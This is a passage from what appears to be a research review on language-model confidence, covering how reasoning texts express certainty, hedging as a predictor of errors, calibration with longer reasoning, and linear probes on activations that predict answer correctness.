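- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) starts from the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. It uses last-layer activations to decide which tokens in a step are closely linked to the previous step, averages the probabilities that pass this filter into a step score $q_i$, and blends that with the running total: $p_i = 0.4\,q_i + 0.6\,p_{i-1}$.
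- DeepConf looks at the five likeliest candidates for each token and averages their negative log-probabilities. The average is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability and the other four have almost none. Dividing by 8 and capping the result at 1 puts it on the required scale.
- Sampling consistency restarts the model from the text before a step, generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and takes the share that a small judge model finds consistent with the original step.

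RCC uses activations only to select and weight token probabilities, and it is not trained on right and wrong answers. Gani and colleagues call it a representation-based probe, but it is not a probe in the sense used here. The study therefore does not compare the reasoning text with an internal estimate of correctness.

The seven models were DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), an 8B model distilled from it (trained on its reasoning texts), Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and two ordinary models (7B and 8B), each with a reasoning-trained counterpart. The five datasets were AIME (olympiad mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (puzzles in story form). The main results cover all five datasets for two models, with 756 to 1,000 questions per dataset. The table rounds to two decimal places, and its last three columns show dataset-level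 faithfulness under each estimator.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling | Faithfulness, RCC | Faithfulness, DeepConf | Faithfulness, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LegalBench | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, MuSR | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
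| DeepSeek-R1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B, LegalBench | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| QwQ-32B, MuSR | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B, SuperGPQA | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
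| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Decisiveness varied more with the subject than with accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B's reasoning text was slightly more decisive on HLE, where it got 6% of the answers right, than on LegalBench, where it got 76% right. Both models' texts were most decisive on olympiad mathematics. This is not necessarily overconfidence, because a text can consist mostly of correct, firmly stated calculations and still reach a wrong answer.

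The faithfulness scores were between 0.65 and 0.79, but wording unrelated to the model's internal confidence could produce similar scores. If a model always sounded 0.5 sure while its internal confidence ranged evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap would be 0.25 and the faithfulness score 0.75. Rank correlations between decisiveness and internal confidence are more informative because they measure whether the two rise and fall together. Across steps, these correlations were 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for sampling.

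Decisiveness and internal confidence are also on different scales, but the formula treats them as if they were on the same one. If a model gives 99% to one token and the other four candidates share the remaining 1% equally, DeepConf's score is only 0.60. With a divisor other than 8, the same text would have a different faithfulness score. The difference in scales also limits what we can conclude from the direction of the mismatch. By RCC, internal confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of cases and fell short in 27%, so the text seemed to express less confidence than the models had internally. By sampling, the two directions were nearly equal, at 46% and 45%.

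The three estimators also disagree about individual texts. QwQ-32B correctly answered a question about whether a sentence overruled an earlier legal holding, in reasoning that included "I'm uncertain" and had an average decisiveness of 0.565. The model's internal confidence was 0.676 by DeepConf, 0.726 by RCC and 0.880 by sampling, and the faithfulness scores ranged from 0.615 to 0.870. On a MuSR story, QwQ-32B wrote three steps and reached the wrong answer with a sampling consistency of 1.0, while DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps and answered correctly with a consistency of 0.535. The wrong answer scored higher because sampling consistency here measured how predictable the next step was, and a simple mistake is very predictable.

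Gani and colleagues also told the models to express their confidence truthfully. One prompt listed permitted phrases with a probability for each. The prompts often raised accuracy (for DeepSeek-R1-8B on AIME, from 0.628 to as much as 0.772) but left average faithfulness almost unchanged.

### Training that makes a model sound hesitant

Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions of the same models that other researchers had trained further on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts.

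| Model | Dataset | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Faithfulness, RCC | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | AIME | 0.793 | 0.882 | 0.775 | 0.819 | 1,300 |
| Llama, reasoning-trained | AIME | 0.634 | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.694 | 9,900 |
| Llama, ordinary | SuperGPQA | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 0.821 | 800 |
| Llama, reasoning-trained | SuperGPQA | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 0.529 | 7,300 |
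| Qwen, ordinary | AIME | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.914 | 900 |
| Qwen, reasoning-trained | AIME | 0.750 | 0.927 | 0.874 | 0.783 | 9,600 |
| Qwen, ordinary | SuperGPQA | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 800 |
| Qwen, reasoning-trained | SuperGPQA | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.642 | 8,100 |

Both models sounded far less sure after the training. Llama's internal confidence stayed level or rose, while Qwen's fell by about 0.09 under DeepConf and hardly moved under RCC. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution reflect their internal uncertainty. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models learn to write "wait" from the reasoning texts they train on.

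The internal confidence could also be high because RCC and DeepConf measure how predictable each token was to the model. A model that has learned to write "Wait, I'm not sure about that" will assign those words high probability, so both estimators can report high confidence in the wording of a step that expresses sincere doubt about its content. The comparison shows that training can greatly change the amount of hesitation while token probabilities stay high, but it doesn't show that the hesitation is empty. Testing whether the hesitant texts are the ones that end in wrong answers requires correctness labels.

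### Hedges as predictors of wrong answers

Pandey and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence. They tested seven reasoning models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Averaged over the 21 pairs of model and benchmark, the hedge-to-verify ratio had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.741 for semantic entropy over ten samples. Combining the ratio with stated confidence gave 0.790, so the text contains some information that the stated number doesn't.

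Reasoning texts with no hedges were especially likely to end in a right answer. They made up a quarter of the total, and 96.1% of them were right, compared with about 80% of all texts. Their frequency varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53% of cases and Qwen3 4B in 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote none in only seven cases, and three of those answers were wrong. For Claude, Gemini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers had only the companies' summaries of the reasoning, which can omit hedges from the original.

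Other studies find a weaker relationship between wording and correctness. *CoRA* (2026) predicted correctness from surface features of the wording, and many of its AUROCs on medical and general science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60. On mathematics questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 was 0.592 after standard reinforcement learning and 0.741 after training designed to align the reasoning with the model's confidence. Hedges in final answers also predict errors poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but three-quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge, and the AUROC was 0.56.

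Some of the predictive power of hedges may come from length. Models write more on questions that are hard for them, and longer texts contain more hedges. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning text for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers, depending on the benchmark. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length alone on MATH-500, though length did worse on other kinds of question in all eight models. Length was a weaker signal on Pandey and colleagues' benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.696. Combining length with stated confidence gave 0.775 and combining hedges with stated confidence gave 0.790, but the difference was not statistically significant.

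*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length directly. On one of two sets of reasoning tasks, hedges were still denser in wrong attempts than in correct ones. On the other, the difference was in the same direction but too uncertain to rely on. So hedging probably carries some information beyond length, but the evidence is weak.

Hedges seem more useful for locating errors within a text than for estimating how many it contains. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a model's medical reasoning step by step, before and after the model was trained on another model's reasoning. Both times, a hedged step was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The training made the steps less factual overall, yet hedging barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42. A reader could have used the hedges to choose which steps to check, but not to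 tell that the whole text had become less reliable.

### Whether longer reasoning improves stated confidence

If the reasoning text contains information about likely errors, a model that reads its own text before stating a confidence should be able to use it. Two studies seem to disagree about whether models do. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, while *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) reports that forcing a model to reason for longer makes its stated confidence much more useful.

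Mei and colleagues measured ECE for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The fuller results in their 2026 version are more mixed than their headline result. On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, where more reasoning hardly helped accuracy, ECE rose and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

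Podolak and Verma tested a 32B distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions from five datasets. They varied its token budget from zero upward, appending "Wait," to make the model continue whenever it tried to stop early. With no reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56. It rose to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens and peaked at 0.88. Stated confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

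Much of the conflict comes from the choice of score, since AUROC ignores the level of confidence and ECE does not. Podolak and Verma's model was right 63% of the time after this moderate amount of reasoning, so its average stated confidence was about 0.63 × 95 + 0.37 × 80 ≈ 89%, about 26 points too high. By Mei and colleagues' standard, it was still badly overconfident. ECE also tends to fall when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, even if its stated confidence stays the same, which may explain the improvement on GPQA.

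The starting points also differ. Podolak and Verma's largest gain came from the first few hundred tokens, whereas low effort in Mei and colleagues' study already included some reasoning. A model trained to reason before answering may also do unusually badly when it has to answer at once. Podolak and Verma also prompted the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned and to avoid overestimating it.

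These differences don't remove the conflict entirely. On factual questions, where longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy in either study, Mei and colleagues saw confidence in wrong answers rise, while Podolak and Verma's scores kept improving. The two studies used different models, prompts and ranges of reasoning length, so they cannot show which of these caused the conflicting results.

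Podolak and Verma draw a stronger conclusion, that the model has no usable sense of its uncertainty until it writes out alternatives. To support this, they gave the reasoning text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which predicted the final answer. The spread of its predictions identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, almost as high as the 0.851 for the first model's stated confidence. That suggests the text contains most of the information in the stated number. But they also instructed GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to its list of options. A wrong final answer could therefore lengthen the list and make the prediction look less certain, which would raise the AUROC. The experiments on Gemma 3 27B described earlier also found an assessment in the model's activations when it had written no reasoning, so the stronger conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

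Newer and related work supports a modest benefit. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that stated confidence became more accurate as the reasoning went on. Removing parts of the text showed that exploring alternatives and backtracking contributed most. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models that could reason at great length. The AUROC of their stated confidence averaged 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in other technical subjects and 0.685 in the humanities, with only 0.574 in law. These figures are well below Podolak and Verma's 0.88, probably partly because Del and colleagues scored each task separately. Podolak and Verma pooled easy school arithmetic with olympiad problems and obscure facts, and questions that differ this much in difficulty are easier to tell apart.

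Two studies often cited on the other side of the debate are weak evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict how confident experts were in scientific statements, which is a different task from judging its own answers. As the model's reasoning budget grew from zero to 384 tokens, its overestimate of their confidence in climate statements grew from 6% to 21.3%.

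Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that calibration first improves with more reasoning and then deteriorates. They tested Llama 3.1 8B at several reasoning lengths on 47 trick questions, and could use only 574 of 1,368 responses across their two models. But their figures for expected calibration error (ECE) fall steadily from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, which would mean calibration kept improving. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. ECE cannot be smaller than that gap when both cover the same answers, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right.

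## Internal probes: how they are trained and how well they predict correctness

A probe needs access to the model's activations and usually a set of answers that someone has already graded.

Kale followed a typical procedure with five open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered sets of 1,800 questions, and a program compared the answers with the reference solutions to produce a verdict $c$ of 1 or 0. Kale saved the activations $h$ at every eighth layer, at the last token before the model would state its confidence. The probe therefore had the same text to work from as the stated number. Kale kept 40% of the questions for testing and fitted the weights $w$ and constant $b$ on the rest by minimising the cross-entropy:

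$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[c_i \log p_i + (1 - c_i)\log(1 - p_i)\bigr], \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

If 70% of the answers with similar activations are correct, the probe's training loss is lowest when it outputs 0.7 for them, so the output can serve as a probability.

A probe has so many weights that it must be tested on new questions. In Qwen3-8B, $h$ contains 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit a thousand verdicts perfectly even if they are random. To limit this overfitting, Kale compressed each vector to 128 numbers before fitting. A small neural network did worse than the formula. On factual questions, the average ECE after the answer was 0.33 with the network and 0.10 with the formula.

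### What the label decides

The same activations can train quite different probes, depending on the label. Suppose a model answers "York" in seven of ten attempts and "Glasgow", the correct answer, in three. One of the York attempts could get any of these labels:

| Label | Value for this attempt | What the probe learns to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer | 0 | The chance that this answer is right |
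| Accuracy over repeated attempts | 0.3 | The chance that a new attempt would be right |
| Sampling agreement | 0.7 | How often the model gives this answer |
| Final answer | York | What the model will answer |

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, used accuracy over 100 attempts as the label. They also proved how it relates to the correctness of a single answer. If a measure gives a question confidence $s$, and the model answers it correctly with probability $\mu$, then

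$$E\bigl[(s - c)^2\bigr] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

The last term comes from the randomness of the model's attempts. In the York example $\mu$ is 0.3, so even a perfect forecast of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on a single attempt. This term doesn't depend on $s$, so for measures that use only the question, repeated attempts make the label less noisy but don't change which measure is best on average. Only a measure that uses the finished answer can do better than a forecast of $\mu$.

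Agreement between sampled answers is an easier label to collect than correctness because nobody has to grade the answers, but both agreement and a probe trained on it miss mistakes that the model repeats. When Yang and colleagues used agreement as the confidence of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, its Brier score on trivia worsened from 0.127 with five samples to 0.141 with twenty. Training a probe to predict the model's final answer also requires no grading, but such a probe measures the model's commitment to an answer rather than its correctness, as in *Reasoning Theater*.

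### Where the probe reads

A probe that reads the end of the question may succeed by recognising hard questions. Later positions add information about the attempt itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tracked a probe's accuracy through the reasoning texts of a distilled 8B version of DeepSeek-R1. They divided each text into stretches that ended in an intermediate answer, and had another model grade those answers. At the end of a stretch, the probe correctly judged whether the answer was right 79% of the time on competition mathematics. It was about 14 points less accurate a tenth of the way through the stretch and 10 points less accurate halfway, so much of the information was available before the answer appeared.

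Probes usually work best on a model's middle layers. In Kale's tests, calibration was typically best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers.

### Combining many tokens

Probing a single token works when the researcher knows which token to read, such as the last token of an intermediate answer. *Reasoning Theater* tested probes on a harder task, predicting DeepSeek-R1's final choice among four options from any point in its reasoning text. A linear probe on the current token was right 31.85% of the time, while a probe that combined all the tokens so far was right 87.98% of the time. The linear probe probably did worse because the model doesn't repeat its current answer in every token's activations. A token in the middle of a calculation, for example, may contain no trace of it. The size of the difference is less certain, because the linear probe used training settings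 chosen for the other probe, whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% depending on those settings.

Sarfati and colleagues describe three ways to combine the activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of $N$ tokens:

$$\phi_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$$

$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}}$$

$$\phi_{\text{covariance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (L^\top x_i)(R^\top x_i)^\top$$

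Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so one informative token among 5,000 hardly affects the result. Attention pooling learns a vector $q$ and gives more weight to tokens whose activations point in a similar direction. Covariance pooling learns two matrices, $L$ and $R$, that each reduce a token's activations to a short list of numbers. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and averages the products over all tokens. This lets the probe detect features that tend to occur together in the same token.

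In all three cases, the probe then takes a weighted sum of the combined numbers, so researchers often call all of them linear. Only mean pooling is linear in the original activations, because its score is the average of the scores that a single-token probe would give:

$$w \cdot \phi_{\text{mean}} + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i + b)$$

In attention pooling, the activations also determine the weights $a_i$, and covariance pooling multiplies activations together. These probes are more flexible, so they might work out something that the model itself never did. *Reasoning Theater* tries to exclude this by training the same attention probe on random labels, which reduced its accuracy to 28%, about chance. But no probe can learn to predict new answers from random labels, however much it can compute, so this control can help detect errors in the evaluation but can't rule out that the probe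 does its own reasoning.

### Probes and stated confidence in three domains

Kale compared probes with stated confidence on factual recall, logic and mathematics. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Domain | Stated AUROC, before answer | Probe AUROC, before answer | Stated AUROC, after answer | Probe AUROC, after answer | Stated ECE, after answer | Probe ECE, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
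| Factual recall | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The probe did better in every comparison. Even before the model answered, the probe's AUROC was slightly higher than that of the confidence the model stated afterwards. These are averages, and the results varied widely between models. In mathematics, the best AUROC after the answer was 0.75 for Qwen3-32B but 0.58 for the smallest Qwen model, not far above chance.

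The ECE results probably exaggerate the probe's advantage. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. Suppose a model is right on 90% of a dataset and always states 90% confidence. Its ECE is 0 on the full dataset but at least 0.25 on a set selected this way. The selection doesn't raise the probe's ECE in the same way because the probe trains on the same altered mix. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers, so it is the safer comparison.

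Kale's main proposal, future confidence distillation, changes the label again. A probe that reads only the question learns to predict the score the after-answer probe will give, instead of the grade of 1 or 0. This raised its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73 on factual recall, from 0.63 to 0.70 on logic and from 0.63 to 0.65 on mathematics. A score such as 0.55 may be a more informative target than a 1 or 0. Kale reports that the method helps with as few as 25 training examples, but the after-answer probe that supplied the scores was trained on the full set of graded answers.

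### Transfer to new tasks

A probe is most useful on questions whose answers nobody has graded, so it needs to work on questions unlike those it trained on. In Kale's results, probes that read only the question were less well calibrated the more the test questions differed from the training questions. With 500 training examples, their average ECE was 0.23 on the same dataset, 0.31 on another dataset in the same domain, and 0.60 in a different domain. The confidence that the models stated before answering had an average ECE of about 0.35, so it was better calibrated than the probes in a new domain.

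Some of this failure comes from carrying over the average accuracy of the training data. In Yang and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-20b was right on 96% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but on only 4% of SimpleQA. A probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA, close to the score from always giving 96%, so it was of little use there without recalibration. A probe can still rank answers well on a new dataset when it is poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on logic puzzles and tested it on AIME, where its AUROC of 0.81 matched that of a probe trained on AIME itself, but its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. Ranking transferred less well from mathematics to the puzzles. Probes trained on two other mathematics datasets had AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.63 on the puzzles, though a probe trained on the puzzles themselves reached only 0.67.

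In other cases the ranking gets worse as well. *The Confidence Manifold* trained a probe for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA and found that its AUROC fell from 0.90 on that dataset to 0.66 on others. New probes trained on each of the other datasets worked well, so the activations did contain information about correctness, but the weights learned on one dataset didn't extract it on another. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROC on an unseen dataset to 0.91, but this made little difference for the much older GPT-2 models.

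Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, ran the broadest test, with over 2,000 probes scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One probe was a small neural network that read middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. On short answers by Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.63 when trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. The probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three comparisons. Only one of eleven trained methods beat 0.57 on unfamiliar data. It scored 0.59 and uses the token probability as one of its inputs. For long answers, token probability was no better than chance, but the probes also fell close to chance on unfamiliar data.

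Design choices, such as which layer a probe reads, can matter much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The same type of network scored 0.54 on familiar data when it read the final layer, not far below the middle-layer version. When trained on one other dataset from the same task, the final-layer version scored −0.12, which is worse than chance, while the middle-layer version scored 0.26.

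How well probes transfer to new datasets also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common verdict when they moved to new datasets, while those for a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of it. Some signal does seem to be common across tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed reasoning states, and they did better than chance on a new task in 587 of 600 cases for each of two models. But between different types of reasoning, the average AUROC was only 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

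### The unequal-supervision objection

Most comparisons give the probe an advantage because it learns from hundreds or thousands of graded answers, often from the same dataset as the test, while the model states its confidence without seeing any. A probe can reach a near-zero ECE just by learning the model's average accuracy and predicting it for every answer, so better calibration alone is weak evidence that the activations contain more information than the stated number. In Sarfati and colleagues' test of an 8B forecasting model, the probe had half the ECE of stated confidence but ranked answers no better.

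The comparison is fairer if the stated number is also fitted to the graded answers. Yang and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated value with the accuracy seen at about that level in the training data. The fitted value never falls as the stated value rises. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Model | Stated, TriviaQA | Stated and recalibrated, TriviaQA | Probe, TriviaQA | Stated, AIME | Stated and recalibrated, AIME | Probe, AIME |
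|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 |

Recalibration closed more than half of the gap on TriviaQA for the two smaller models. The probe still beat the recalibrated number on all seven datasets in the study for Olmo and on five for Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe tied on one dataset and won on none.

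The stated number may have had an advantage in that last result. The probe read only the end of the question, whereas the prompt told the models to reason before giving a probability. Of the three models, only gpt-oss-20b was running as a reasoning model, and it may have partly solved the problem before stating its confidence. A fair comparison must therefore also give both methods the same text and the same amount of computation.

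An evaluation should also report a ranking measure, because recalibration can give a good Brier score to confidence values that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B was right on only 3% of SimpleQA questions, and recalibration cut the Brier score of its stated confidence from 0.467 to 0.027, slightly better than the probe's 0.031. Yet the stated confidence and the probe both had a rank correlation with accuracy of less than 0.04. Both reflected how rarely the model was right, but they didn't identify which questions it would get right.

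Isotonic regression can't put answers in a new order, so a probe's lead in AUROC usually survives it. The supervision is still unequal, because training can combine thousands of activation values in the way that best ranks answers on one dataset, while recalibration can only rescale a single number. Testing both on a new dataset removes part of this advantage. Sarfati and colleagues did so with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence. They fitted the probe on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on 580 responses to problems from other competitions. The probe's AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probability, the best of the alternatives, which included stated confidence. Recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly better ECE than the probe, 0.125 compared with 0.143.

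## Does a probe read the model's belief or the difficulty of the question?

It is natural to describe the probe's 0.665 for York as the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. That description depends on an inference:

1. A probe can predict from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right.
2. So the model represents its own chance of being right.
3. So the probe's output is the model's degree of belief in its answer.

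The probe results so far support the claim that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer will be correct, at least for questions like those the probe trained on. They don't by themselves show that the model has a belief about its chances. A teacher who has marked hundreds of exams can predict how many students will fail a question without knowing how confident the students are, and a probe may work in the same way. The activations have to represent a question's topic and wording for the model to answer it. A probe trained on graded answers can therefore learn which topics tend to lead to errors, even if the model represents nothing about its own chances of being right. If the model does represent those chances, the information may still have no effect on its output, and it would then be odd to call it a belief.

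### Conditions for a belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish two views of what a credence is. Mentalists hold that it is a real mental state that helps to cause an agent's behaviour, while behaviourists hold that it is a construct we derive from the agent's choices. The best-known way to derive it uses bets, as Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) explain in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. Suppose a bet costs $C$ and pays $S$ if a claim is true. An agent equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price has a credence of $C/S$ in the claim. For example, someone equally willing to buy or sell for 60p a bet that pays £1 if the answer is York has a credence of 0.6 in that answer. Both views connect credence with behaviour, but training a probe on graded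 answers does not test that connection.

Bets are hard to apply to language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model. They set four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

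- Accuracy: what we decode from the representation is mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs obey logic and the rules of probability, and they stay the same when we rephrase a sentence.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model uses the representation in the way a belief would be used to determine its output.

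These conditions were written for beliefs about whether a sentence is true, but they also apply to the belief that an answer is right. Coherence, for example, would require a probe's scores for York and Glasgow, as rival answers to one question, to add up to no more than 1.

A probe's accuracy is weak evidence by itself that it detects truth, because other properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth in any practical dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts. They had learned something other than truth, because their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after training the probes on other negated sentences.

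Many probes transfer poorly to new tasks, which is evidence against uniformity. But Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical condition, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that better methods could decode.

Training a probe on correctness is also a problem when the model's beliefs are false. If a model firmly but wrongly believes that the answer is York, a probe that reads its belief should give a high score, but training on correctness pushes the score down. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compared wrong answers that a model endorsed with right answers that it rejected. Directions fitted only to correctness labels usually gave higher scores to the endorsed wrong answers, except in the early layers. This is a fault in an error detector, but we would expect it if the direction reflected the model's own judgement.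 The direction could also reflect something that influences the judgement, such as how plausible an answer sounds.

Keeling and Street also point out that a model could represent a claim as true without attaching any degree of confidence to it. A probe's formula returns a number between 0 and 1 whatever the activations represent, so the precision of a score like 0.665 may come entirely from the probe.

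### Difficulty that several models share

As Kale's tests also showed, probes can predict success before a model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the end of the question, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did better than the confidence the models stated in advance. Among models that sometimes replied "I don't know", that reply correlated strongly with the probe's score. These results could mean that the models anticipate their own failures, or that the probes detect obscure questions, which most models get wrong and which are more likely to lead to "I don't know".

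Probes clearly read some properties of the question. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a probe could read a problem's difficulty at every layer of four reasoning models. The four models' readings ranked the problems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.926, so they give little information about any one model. Surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in the readings.

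Difficulty for people is different from difficulty for a particular model, though, and activations contain information about both. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict each before the model answered. Both kinds of probe did better than baselines that used only the question's words or length. Difficulty for people was easier to predict. Predictions of the model's own success rate got worse when GPT-OSS used more reasoning, perhaps because more of the outcome then depended on reasoning it had not yet done.

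So probes detect more than how hard people find a question. But a question that is easy for people and hard for one model may be hard for other models too, since they train on similar text. Testing for self-knowledge therefore requires comparing a model's predictions of its own success with another model's predictions of the first model's success.

### Comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's

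Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using whole language models instead of small probes. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which questions each of the two would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If a model had private information about its chances, it should have predicted its own results better than the other model did.

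When the predictors saw only the question, Llama was 77.6% accurate and Qwen 78.2%. When they also saw the answer, Qwen was better at predicting both models' results, including Llama's own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it recognise a wrong answer whichever model gave it.

Training on other models' results also improved predictions. A Qwen3-8B predictor trained on the results of eight models ranked Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for one trained only on Llama's own results. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROCs were 0.865 and 0.811. Much of the ability to predict errors therefore transfers from one model to another.

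The comparison that used only questions is less decisive than it looks. Llama 3 70B gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would also be about 78% accurate. Two predictors that barely improve on that baseline will have similar accuracy even if one of them uses private information.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, identified another way such comparisons can miss private information. They studied Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). They saved each model's activations at the last token of each question, from every fifth layer, and trained probes to predict whether a given target model would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations. Others used activations from another model given the same question,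 or from an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions.

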